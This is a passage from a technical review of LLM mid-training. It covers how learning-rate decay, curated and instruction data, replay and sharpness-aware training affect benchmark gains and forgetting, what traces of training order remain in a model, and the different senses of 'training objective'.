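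Averaging is a third cause of the released model's gain, since Walsh and colleagues made the model by averaging three late-phase runs. In tests on six mixtures, the averaged model beat the best single run by 0.3 to 2.0 points on the multiple-choice average and by about 0.6 points on MMLU. So of the 3.9 points that the 7B model gained on MMLU, roughly 2 came from the decay, perhaps 0.6 from averaging, and the remaining 1.3 or so from the data. They report that averaging always matched or beat the best single run, but in one of the six cases the GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to 43.0.

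The decay would probably have contributed more to the gain under a different schedule, such as WSD. OLMo 2 7B followed a cosine curve planned for 5 trillion tokens, and the developers stopped it at about 4 trillion. By then the learning rate had already fallen to roughly a fifth of its peak, so the control measures only the effect of the last part of the decay. A WSD run starts its late phase at the full rate, so the decay has more noise to remove.

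*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared runs with and without a full decay from a constant learning rate, using the same data, and found that the decay lowered the loss by about 2.45%. The effect hardly depended on the batch size or on how long the model had trained. Diffusion models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, so the figure may not apply exactly to ordinary language models. In *Straight to Zero*, which tested ordinary language models, decaying the rate to zero over the whole run gave a loss about 5% lower than a constant rate did.

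### Where the two effects don't add up

The subtraction assumes an order, with the decay first and the new data second. A complete test would need a fourth run, with the new data and an undiminished learning rate. If $S_{\text{const}}$ is its score, the interaction between the two changes is

$$I = S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{const}} + S_{\text{start}}$$

When $I$ is zero, the order doesn't matter. When it is positive, the decay and the data together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, and the subtraction above includes all of that extra gain in the data's share. Walsh and colleagues didn't report the fourth run, so $I$ is unknown for OLMo 2.

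The data and the learning rate can interact strongly. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, saving all the mathematics data for the end of training helped or hurt depending on the learning rate, so no fixed percentage split between data and decay can describe the gain.

Li and colleagues, who trained Bilibili's Index models, compared cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without a higher share of curated data over the last 10% of training. WSD with curated data had the best average on six multiple-choice benchmarks, at 38.10. Cosine with curated data scored slightly below plain cosine. In a separate test with a 0.1-billion-parameter model, the two schedules ended at nearly the same loss and similar benchmark scores when the data didn't change. They conclude that a schedule matters mainly through how it combines with the data.

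They suggest that a model needs time to adapt to new data, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for that. This agrees with the weights calculated earlier, which were about four times as high for the last tenth of training under WSD as under cosine. But a low weight explains only why curated data would help little, not why they would hurt. The small drop in scores under cosine may be noise, because the best model was not far above chance (about 25 on these tests) and each configuration seems to have had one run.

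OLMo 2 is also evidence against a strong version of the explanation. Its late phase covered little more than 1% of the training tokens, at an average learning rate of about a tenth of the peak, and the new data still raised the GSM8K score by 25 points. Perhaps a model can learn to solve a new kind of problem from small updates but needs larger ones to improve on broad exams.

### Instruction data under a fixed schedule

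Li and colleagues also isolated the effect of instruction data by running two decays of 50,000 steps from the same checkpoint, one on natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopedias, and one with 7% instruction data added. Scores rose sharply in both runs once the decay began. The run with instruction data scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU (51.21 against 43.75), 16.1 higher on GSM8K (28.89 against 12.81) and 17 higher on each of two sets of school science questions. It scored lower on HellaSwag (57.80 against 63.21), where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

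The developers of MiniCPM asked whether instruction data do more in the decay phase than in the fine-tuning afterwards. All of their models went through a decay and then fine-tuning on instructions:

| Model | Data during the decay | Fine-tuning tokens | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4B | old mixture | 4 billion | 40.0 | 44.6 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 2.4B | with curated and instruction data | 4 billion | 52.6 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 30.4 |
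| 1.2B | old mixture | 6 billion | 40.9 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 43.9 |
| 1.2B | old mixture | 12 billion | 41.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 43.9 |
| 1.2B | with curated and instruction data | 6 billion | 49.1 | 49.6 | 31.8 | 44.5 |

Doubling the fine-tuning data barely helped the smaller model. Adding curated data during the learning-rate decay raised its score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, by 8 points, although its GSM8K score fell by 2.4. Every model had a decay, so these gains come from the data. The test doesn't show how much came from the instruction data, because the developers added other high-quality text at the same time.

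Kotha and Liang found the same advantage when they measured loss. Putting the target text at the end of pretraining was more data-efficient than fine-tuning on it separately, by a factor of 2.77 for instructions, 6.37 for mathematics and 9.92 for code. They think this is probably because fine-tuning restarts the optimizer and raises the learning rate again.

These data effects on MMLU are much larger than in OLMo 2, where adding instructions made no difference. The model in that test was bigger and already scored above 60, so it could clearly handle multiple-choice questions. A model with 1 or 2 billion parameters may need to train on a few million questions with answers before its score reflects what it has already learned. If so, part of the small models' gain comes from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

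### Larger models

Meta's test with the training sets of GSM8K and MATH supports the same conclusion, with large gains for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and almost none for the 405-billion version. Meta compared the models before and after annealing, so its figures combine the effects of the data and the decay. OLMo 2's control suggests that the decay adds little on GSM8K, so the 8B model's gain probably comes mostly from the data.

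The evidence does not show that late data generally stop mattering as models grow. In OLMo 2, the late phase removed 42% of GSM8K errors at 1B, 57% at 7B, 60% at 13B and 52% at 32B, with no downward trend. The gain in points fell from 43 at 7B to 23 at 32B, but the larger model had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The 405B result may have more to do with that model's very low final learning rate than with its size.

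### What the gains cost

Data added late in training can improve one skill and lower scores on another, even when the learning-rate schedule is the same. Olmo 3 compared a run that used synthetic reasoning problems in mathematics and programming with a run on web text alone. With the reasoning data, GSM8K rose from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, while MMLU fell from 55.2 to 53.7. The full mixture did not show this kind of drop. In 100-billion-token trials, a mixture with reasoning traces and instructions scored higher than one without them on every group of benchmarks, including multiple choice.

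*PRISM* found larger losses. Its researchers at IBM trained each of seven released base models on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science, conversations and general web text. For the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3, the average of five general benchmarks fell from 68.1 to 64.9, with losses of more than 5 points each on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and Winogrande (a test of common sense). A sixth benchmark, GSM8K, rose by 18 points, so the average of all six barely moved, from 66.15 to 66.48, and the researchers describe general performance as preserved. The six-benchmark average fell for five of the seven models, by as much as 5.5 points for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small.

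The worst loss was in handling long texts. Granite 3.3 scored 59.09 on RULER, a retrieval test, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. After training on mathematics and code in sequences of about 8,000 tokens, it scored 6.46. A thousand steps of long-context training raised the score to 38.41, or to 42.16 when 15% of the original model's parameters were averaged in first. This loss is a serious drawback of mid-training after long-context extension. IBM's researchers recommend that order based on evidence from a single 3-billion-parameter model.

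Replay and a moderate learning rate can limit the loss of general abilities during a late training phase. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model that trained on 65 billion tokens with 20% replay stayed within 1.2 points of its starting scores in knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense. Raising replay to 40% brought no clear benefit. Too high a learning rate damaged general abilities even with replay, so the loss depends on the schedule as well as the data.

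### What survives post-training

Most people only use models after post-training, so a gain that disappears during post-training matters little to them. The MiniCPM scores come from fine-tuned models, which means the data effect survived fine-tuning in that case.

The gain from learning-rate decay may not survive fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models with decay in pretraining, in mid-training, in both or in neither. Keeping the rate constant in pretraining and decaying it to zero in mid-training gave the best scores at the end of mid-training. After fine-tuning, the order reversed, and the model trained without decay in either stage did best. The researchers found that decay left a 1-billion-parameter model in a sharper minimum, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more, and this may make the model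 harder to adapt. If the result holds for models like OLMo 2, much of the multiple-choice gain from decay could be lost in the finished assistant.

Which tokens count toward the loss can matter as much as the learning-rate schedule or the choice of text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes two runs on 100 billion tokens of text that included records of a model using software tools. One run left the tools' responses out of the loss, and the other counted them. After the same fine-tuning, the first model solved 37.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the second solved 27.5%.

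*PRISM* mid-trained finished base models and followed them through reinforcement learning (RL). The base models had probably already had their learning-rate decay, so the gains should mostly reflect the data. The gains also reflect a change of style. According to IBM Research, Granite's average answer to a set of competition problems grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 after mid-training, as the model began to write out its reasoning.

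The researchers used two mid-training mixtures, with and without science, and then ran RL on mathematics and code alone. The scores below are for the mixture without science first and with it second:

| Model | Science before RL | Science after RL | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 / 21.0 | 23.1 / 34.0 | 38.0 / 36.4 | 42.6 / 39.8 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 19.0 / 29.1 | 35.5 / 52.9 | 45.0 / 48.8 | 53.2 / 52.0 |
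| Mistral 7B | 16.0 / 24.1 | 29.1 / 40.9 | 29.3 / 41.3 | 48.6 / 48.3 |

The advantage in science grew during RL, although the RL problems contained no science. For Llama it went from 1.5 points to 11. Mistral's 12-point advantage in mathematics disappeared completely. A score at the end of mid-training is therefore a poor guide to what a mixture will be worth later. (These are the best checkpoints from each RL run, which flatters all of them somewhat.)

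Scores at the end of mid-training can even be misleading about performance after RL. On 200 of the competition problems, the hybrid model Nemotron-H's score fell from 66.6% to 61.6% after mid-training, then reached 83.0% after RL. On the full set of 500, under different test settings, *PRISM* reports that the same model's score rose from 49.5 to 76.6 after mid-training.

The changes in the model's parameters help explain why the choice of data has lasting effects. Mid-training changed more than 90% of Granite's parameters by at least 1%, while RL changed about 4% of them by that much. The mixtures with and without science moved the parameters almost equally far, by 17.5% and 17.7% of their original size, but the directions of the two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.52 (1 would mean the same direction). Both runs had the same training budget, so the data seem to have mainly determined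 the direction of the change rather than its size.

Models given RL without mid-training did much worse. Granite ended about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science. This comparison favours mid-training, though, because the mid-trained models had trained on 27 billion more tokens.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that advantage by giving every model about the same compute after pretraining. They trained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic steps to solve. They then divided the remaining compute between mid-training and RL, both of which used problems with 11 to 14 steps. On problems with 15 to 20 steps, which the pretrained model almost never solved, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%.

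The best split of compute between mid-training and RL depended on how hard the test problems were. Spending most of the compute on mid-training worked best for problems like those in the late data, while spending 80% on RL worked best for harder ones. The models were tiny and were trained only on these problems, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to a general language model.

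## What is left of the earlier phases at the end of training?

The late phase changes the same parameters that hold what the model learned earlier. It can overwrite some of that learning, as happened when mid-training on short sequences ruined Granite's handling of long texts. It can also add new skills and leave the old ones mostly intact. A third possibility is that the earlier training may limit what the model can still learn. Experiments have found all three. Much depends on how much general text stays in the mixture and how large the late updates are.

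### When lowering one loss raises another

Let $J_P$ be the population loss on the pretraining data and $J_T$ the loss on a later target, such as code. A small gradient step on the target changes the pretraining loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla J_P,\nabla J_T\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, it is positive, and training on code also makes the model better at predicting web text. If they point in broadly opposite directions, it is negative, and each step on code causes some forgetting of web text.

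Replay changes the direction of the step. If pretraining data have weight $w$ in the batch and the target has the rest, the change in pretraining loss is about

$$-\eta\left(w\,\lVert\nabla J_P\rVert^2+(1-w)\,\langle\nabla J_P,\nabla J_T\rangle\right)$$

The replayed data's contribution to each update always lowers the pretraining loss. If the gradients on the replayed and new data are equally long and 120 degrees apart, their inner product is minus half their squared length, and the pretraining loss stops rising once a third of the batch is replay.

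Liu and colleagues extend this to a whole fine-tuning run of $K$ steps. They assume that both losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change at a limited rate ($L_P$ for the pretraining loss), and that the learning rate is small enough. If $a_k$ is the inner product of the two gradients after $k$ steps, the total forgetting has an upper bound:

$$J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0)\;\le\;\eta\,\Bigl[L_P\bigl(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^*\bigr)-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}a_k\Bigr]$$

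Here $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $J_T^*$ is the lowest possible loss on the target. The sum measures how far the gradients agree or conflict during fine-tuning. The other term measures how much the model still has to learn. This matters because learning more requires moving the parameters further, and moving them through a curved loss surface can raise the pretraining loss even when the gradients agree. A late phase that includes some code lowers $J_T(\theta_0)$, leaving less for fine-tuning to do.

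The bound counts only the forgetting that happens after $\theta_0$, so a late phase could do well on this measure even if it had caused most of the forgetting itself before that point. The experiments of Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by directly comparing the pretraining loss of the finished models.

### Mixing in code and mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, built like the Pythia models, on 128 billion tokens. The control runs used only C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The other runs added one specialised source to the C4 text partway through and kept it until the end:

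| Added source | Share of the mixture | Added after |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 12.6 billion tokens |
| Mathematics | 12% | about 42 billion |
| Instructions (FLAN) | 5% | about 84 billion |
| General knowledge and dialogue | 20% | about 84 billion |
| Better-filtered web pages | 20% | about 84 billion |

They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets: Python functions, GSM8K, science questions and a set of 1,000 general instructions. The main results for the 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over five fine-tuning runs, were:

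| Fine-tuned on | Added during pretraining | Loss on the target | Loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | nothing | 2.174 | 3.075 |
| Python | code | 1.888 | 3.070 |
| Python | mathematics | 2.175 | 3.057 |
| GSM8K | nothing | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| GSM8K | code | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 0.851 | 3.018 |

Matching data helped a lot, and the models also did better on C4, although they had seen less of it. The gain on C4 was tiny for code (0.005) but clear for mathematics (0.116). In these cases the specialised text added to the earlier learning without overwriting it. A mismatch could do slight harm. After fine-tuning on science questions, the model that had seen code was worse by 0.015 on the target and by 0.044 on C4.

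The other three sources changed the 1-billion-parameter model's target losses by at most 0.002. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to how close each source is to the target. They compared token frequencies across the datasets and found that a source helped most when it was much closer to the target than C4 was, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest model. But the three weak sources were also introduced last, when the learning rate had fallen to about a third of its peak. The instruction runs contained about 2 billion instruction tokens, while the code runs contained about 23 billion code tokens. The comparison therefore partly reflects when each source was introduced and how much of it was used.

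The same problem affects their comparison of mixing with a complete switch to specialised text, which they ran on the two smallest models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the mixture gave the lowest loss on both Python and C4. The loss on Python was 2.314 without code, 2.134 with the 20% mixture and 2.219 after a full switch, and the corresponding losses on C4 were 5.254, 5.079 and 5.369. However, the full switch came after 83 billion tokens, whereas the mixture began after 12.6 billion. If we weight each code token by the learning rate when the model saw it, the mixture supplied the equivalent of about 11.5 billion tokens at the peak rate and the switch only about 5 billion, despite using twice as much code. We therefore can't tell how much of the mixture's advantage came from diluting the code.

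### Is there a plasticity window?

Liu and colleagues also varied when they added code and how much they added. An 80% share gave the best results on code when it started early, but when code started after 105 billion tokens, 80% did substantially worse than 10%. Increasing the share did not make up for starting later. Results got worse from 10% starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has a plasticity window, a period in which it can still adapt to very different data, and that high shares of new data work only during that period.

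The learning rate is an obvious alternative explanation, because these runs followed a cosine schedule from $3\times10^{-4}$ down to $10^{-6}$. At 105 billion tokens the rate was about a tenth of its peak, and after that it averaged about 3% of the peak. Across the three runs with growing shares, the amount of code rose from about 9 billion tokens to 13 billion. But weighted by the learning rate, it fell from 3.0 billion to 2.9 billion and then to 1.5 billion, so even a perfectly flexible model would probably have learned less in the third run.

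The theory in the same paper can't separate the two explanations. Its update rule for the late phase is

$$\varphi_{u+1}=\varphi_u-\alpha\,s(t+u)\,g_u$$

where $\varphi_u$ are the parameters, $g_u$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $s$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that never increases. Liu and colleagues interpret $s$ as plasticity or as a stand-in for the weaker leverage of later updates. A falling learning rate has exactly the same form.

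A low learning rate alone doesn't explain why a mixture with 80% code did worse than one with 10% when both were introduced at the same late point. The 80% mixture supplied eight times as much code at the same learning rates, so its advantage should have shrunk but not reversed. Perhaps the sudden change in data disrupted the model, and the remaining updates were too small for it to recover. This explanation would require a low learning rate but no loss of plasticity.

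*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* provides the best evidence against the idea that a model becomes less able to learn new material as it trains. Its model had already trained on 200 billion tokens, yet with a constant learning rate it still learned mathematics best when the data switched completely near the end. But the experiment measured loss only before fine-tuning.

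*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, shows how much an earlier schedule can limit a later phase. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models with several learning-rate schedules, then mid-trained them on OLMo 2's late mixture. One model followed a cosine schedule down to a tenth of the peak rate in pretraining and decayed further in mid-training. It finished 10.1 points behind a model that started mid-training at the peak rate and decayed to zero.

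The learning rate during mid-training may not be the only thing that affects the final result. A WSD model and a cosine model both entered mid-training at a tenth of the peak rate and stayed there, yet the WSD model finished 3 points ahead. WSD models also did better than cosine models in a similar experiment without mid-training, so this one may already have been ahead when mid-training began.

Timing can also matter when the learning rate is constant. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied weight decay for only part of training. In models with 162 million parameters, applying it for 320 updates early in training lowered the final loss by 0.0172 compared with no weight decay. Applying it late did harm, although both periods fell in the constant-rate phase and shrank the parameters by the same factor. Something other than the learning rate therefore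 changes as a model trains, but the experiment tested weight decay, and new data may behave differently.

In experiments on timing, the effect of starting something early is hard to separate from the effect of the training that follows. In an experiment on models of 405 million parameters, weight decay from the start did worse than weight decay from 20% of the way through when the finished models were compared, but better when models were compared after equal amounts of training without weight decay. Similarly, code introduced early is followed by more training, and the model is younger and the learning rate higher when it arrives. Repeating the grid of starting times and code shares at a constant learning rate would show whether much of a plasticity window remains once the difference in learning rate is removed.

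### How much general text to keep

Kotha and Liang found that replay can raise performance on the target, but developers mainly use it to protect what the model already knows. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, tested this protection on a 124-million-parameter model, using 20 billion tokens of general text and a small corpus of solved logic puzzles. When they mixed the puzzles into the last part of pretraining, the loss on general text stayed close to that of a model trained without puzzles, even after about four passes over the puzzle corpus. Training on the puzzles in a separate stage after pretraining led to a substantially higher loss on general text and lower scores on general benchmarks, even in the best of six versions.

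Forgetting can be severe when training moves from one domain to the next. *ACLArena* (2026) tracked a model through successive post-training stages on mathematics, web search and e-commerce, and then a final stage. The score on a search benchmark fell from 45.2 to 14.6 when e-commerce training began, then rose to 33.5 in the final stage. The mathematics score fell from 25.8 to 23.3 after the search stage and to 6.0 after e-commerce, then rose to 10.2 in the final stage. The partial recoveries suggest that the model had kept some of the skill but stopped using it, although the final stage may also have retaught some of it.

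Developers need to know how much replay is enough. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, propose a way to estimate this without many full training runs. They compute an update direction $\Delta$ from a candidate mixture and look for the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction raises the loss on some other text. If the loss surface is roughly quadratic there, this critical learning rate is

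$$\eta_c\approx\frac{2\,g^\top\Delta}{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the other loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. The limit is low when the gradients barely agree or when the surface curves sharply. Kalra and colleagues call $2/\eta_c$ the relative critical sharpness, and finding it takes only about five or six evaluations of the loss.

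An experiment on OLMo 2 7B at the end of general pretraining measured critical sharpness on several tasks, using mixtures of web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, critical sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks, so even small steps could damage the model's predictions of web text. When the mixture was nearly all web text, mathematics and MMLU limited the step size instead. A mixture of about 70% web text allowed the largest step that was safe for all the tasks.

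Kalra and colleagues then trained the model for 1 billion tokens at a range of web shares and learning rates. GSM8K scores improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but those settings hurt MMLU scores. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the prediction and to the roughly 50% used for OLMo 2. The agreement is encouraging, but each test run was a fiftieth as long as OLMo 2's late phase, and the prediction describes only the first step away from the pretrained model.

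### Making earlier learning harder to damage

Developers can also try to make the model less sensitive to later updates. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for a well-trained model, whose pretraining gradient is close to zero. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about

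$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

Forgetting is therefore the squared distance the parameters move times half the curvature in the direction they move. The small distance helps explain why reinforcement learning did so little to undo mid-training in *PRISM*. Reinforcement learning changed the parameters 370 to 580 times less than mid-training did, and a standard measure of similarity between the models' internal representations before and after it stayed above 0.998 out of 1.

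To reduce the curvature, Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after the worst small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;J_P(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each update, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the parameters a small step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training. When 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned to the same loss on code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 after ordinary training and by about 0.1 after SAM.

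The advantage grew with longer pretraining, because ordinary training made the models increasingly fragile. Kalra and colleagues likewise found that the critical sharpness of OLMo 2 7B kept rising through most of pretraining and through mid-training. A heavily trained model may still change easily, but the changes do more damage to what it had learned, whereas a plasticity window suggests that the model becomes rigid.

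A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay also reduced forgetting. Decaying over 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but decaying over 5%, the shortest that Watts and colleagues tried, gave the best balance between learning code and forgetting web text. Using SAM only during the decay kept much of its benefit for about 10% more compute.

Watts and colleagues tested this last recipe on OLMo 2 1B, switching the optimizer to SAM for its 50-billion-token late phase. The SAM model scored slightly lower on benchmarks before fine-tuning, 42.9 compared with 43.2. It then lost 31% less when they fine-tuned it on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. They found no improvement in forgetting when they fine-tuned it on a collection of texts about music. Flatness in general doesn't guarantee flatness in the direction a particular dataset pushes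 the model.

Yano and colleagues found sharper minima after learning-rate decay, which fits this account. In their 1-billion-parameter models, curvature was two to three times as high after a decay as after training at a constant rate. Across the schedules they tried, models with higher curvature tended to do worse after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71 from only a handful of models. The 8-billion-parameter model whose learning rate never decayed in pretraining or mid-training scored 1.1 points above the best alternative after fine-tuning. The gap was 1.4 points for a smaller model trained on 2 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 500 billion more. These scores measure performance after fine-tuning rather than forgetting, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

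### Traces of the order of training

A model can also retain signs of when it learned something, but the first large test, in *Pythia* (2023), found almost no such signs in the passages that models could reproduce word for word.

A more sensitive test does find traces. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare models to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new. To test whether a second model derives from a first, they measure the probability that the second gives to examples from the first's training data, and check whether it tends to be higher for examples that came later in training. Because the first model's developers shuffled their data, an unrelated model should show this pattern only by chance.

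The tests covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was about one in a hundred million or less. Three of the models with the weakest traces had also forgotten a lot, with losses on pretraining data of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the original models.

Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the first pass through the data in one OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training, and in a later version after another 2.3 trillion. But the correlations in their tests of unmodified models were only between 0.001 and 0.1, so detecting them took a very large number of examples. A trace this weak can be statistically certain across many examples and make almost no difference to any single prediction. This is consistent with the re-evaluation curves of Bergsma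 and colleagues, in which the loss on early batches was about the same as on unseen text.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for the order of training in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so that the model could not use what it had already learned about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. Then, for each alias, they gave the model a question that was not in the training data and recorded the activations.

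The average activations for the six groups fell roughly on a straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane. A simple linear classifier could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in its training data. For a model trained on all six groups from the start, in mixed order, accuracy was 50%, the level of chance. Matching the groups on the size and spread of their activations, or on the model's confidence, removed only a small part of the signal.

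Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for another 30 passes over all six groups shuffled together. Accuracy fell only to about 63%, although nothing in this training rewarded the model for keeping the groups apart. The signal mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on a group. When they trained on an old group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. The model could also learn to use the signal. After two-stage training and some practice at naming the stage in which an alias had appeared, it named the correct stage about 80% of the time for aliases outside the practice set.

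The experiments used fine-tuning on artificial facts in models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that the phases of a real pretraining run leave the same kind of trace. The trace was also much weaker for individual training examples. When both stages covered the same people but used different questions about them, a classifier identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed that signal completely.

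## Does a changing mixture mean a changing objective?

Researchers use the word "objective" for at least four things, and a new mixture changes only some of them:

| Meaning | What it refers to | Does a new mixture change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss formula | the penalty for each token, $-\log p_\theta$ | No |
| Population loss | the expected penalty over the whole mixture, $J_w(\theta)$ | Yes, unless the sources are identical |
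| Ideal predictor | the probabilities that would make the population loss as low as possible | In some contexts |
| Developers' aim | the abilities that developers want the finished model to have | Not by itself |

Training updates follow the gradient of the population loss, so changing the mixture in a late phase changes the objective being optimized. The effect on the model's predictions depends on how much the data sources conflict, how large the model is and how long the phase lasts.

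Published work moves freely between these meanings. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* gives the training objective a time subscript. If $\gamma(t)$ is the share of curated data at time $t$, its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \gamma(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{curated}}(\theta) + (1-\gamma(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{web}}(\theta)$$

which changes whenever the mixture does. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) likewise uses "training objective" for the expected loss under a given mixture. By contrast, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, trained translation models on one language pair and then on a mixture of two, and noted that the training objectives were the same in both phases. They meant the loss formula.

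Tu and colleagues use "objective" in three of these senses in one survey. They write that mid-training keeps the "same next-token prediction objective", and that a good learning-rate schedule can accommodate "shifting optimization objectives". They also list the mid-training objectives of well-known models, meaning eight kinds of ability, including mathematics, coding and handling long texts. These statements are consistent, but they will seem contradictory to a reader who takes "objective" in the same sense throughout.

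The developers' aim lies outside the training loss. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, describe the choice of a mixture as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{target}}(f_w)\qquad\text{where}\qquad f_w = \arg\min_{f}\ \sum_i w_i\,L_i(f)$$

The inner problem is to find the model $f_w$ with the lowest loss on the mixture. Developersz choose the mixture weights in the outer problem, looking for those whose model does best on some target they care about. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) uses the same two levels and allows the mixture weights to change from stage to stage. A late phase can therefore change the inner problem without changing the outer one.

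A source's training weight doesn't measure how much developers care about it. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) separates the weights used in training from the weights that express importance. In its theory, a developer who cares equally about all sources should still train more on the ones that are harder to learn.

### When the ideal prediction changes

Imagine a predictor that can represent any pattern and has unlimited data. After a context $c$, its best probability for a token $x$ is simply how often $x$ follows $c$ in the mixture:

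$$q^*(x\mid c) = \sum_i P(i\mid c)\,p_i(x\mid c),\qquad P(i\mid c) = \frac{w_i\,p_i(c)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(c)}$$

Here $p_i(c)$ is how common the context is in source $i$, $p_i(x\mid c)$ is how often $x$ follows it there, and $P(i\mid c)$ is the probability that the context came from source $i$. The second formula is Bayes' rule, with the mixture weights as the prior. Before any context is given, the probability of each source is its mixture weight, and each token of context updates that probability.

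The idea is older than large language models. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) describes predictors of this kind, whose weights form a prior over possible sources. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applied the idea to language models, arguing that a model trained on a mixture implicitly infers the hidden concept behind its prompt. Thudi and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the ideal model for a mixture is the average of the sources' ideal models, weighted by $w$. This is true when a model assigns a probability to a whole document at once, but when the model conditions on a context, $P(i\mid c)$ must replace the fixed weights.

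The mixture weights affect the best prediction only when the context could have come from several sources that continue it differently. If the context makes its source clear, one of the $P(i\mid c)$ is close to 1 and the weights drop out. For example, halfway down a page of Python, the best prediction is the same whether code makes up 2% of the mixture or 20%. The weights also drop out when the possible sources have the same distribution over what comes next.

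Suppose a phrase occurs 2 times per million tokens in web text and 40 times per million in mathematics. A digit follows it 10% of the time in web text and 80% of the time in mathematics. If developers raise the share of mathematics from 5% to 40%, and the rest is web text, the ideal prediction changes as follows:

| | 5% mathematics | 40% mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences per million tokens, from mathematics | 2.0 | 16.0 |
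| Occurrences per million tokens, from web text | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Probability that the phrase comes from mathematics | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Ideal probability of a digit | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Nothing has changed within either source, but a digit has gone from slightly less likely than not to the clear favourite.

If several paragraphs of algebra come before the phrase, so that the context as a whole is 10,000 times as common in mathematics as in web text, the ideal probability is 0.799 under the old mixture and 0.800 under the new one. The new mixture multiplies the odds in favour of mathematics by 12.7 in every context, which is equivalent to about 3.7 bits of evidence. If each token of context supplied half a bit, seven or eight tokens would match that. Most of the change in predictions should therefore occur at the beginnings of documents, after short prompts, and in text that mixes styles.

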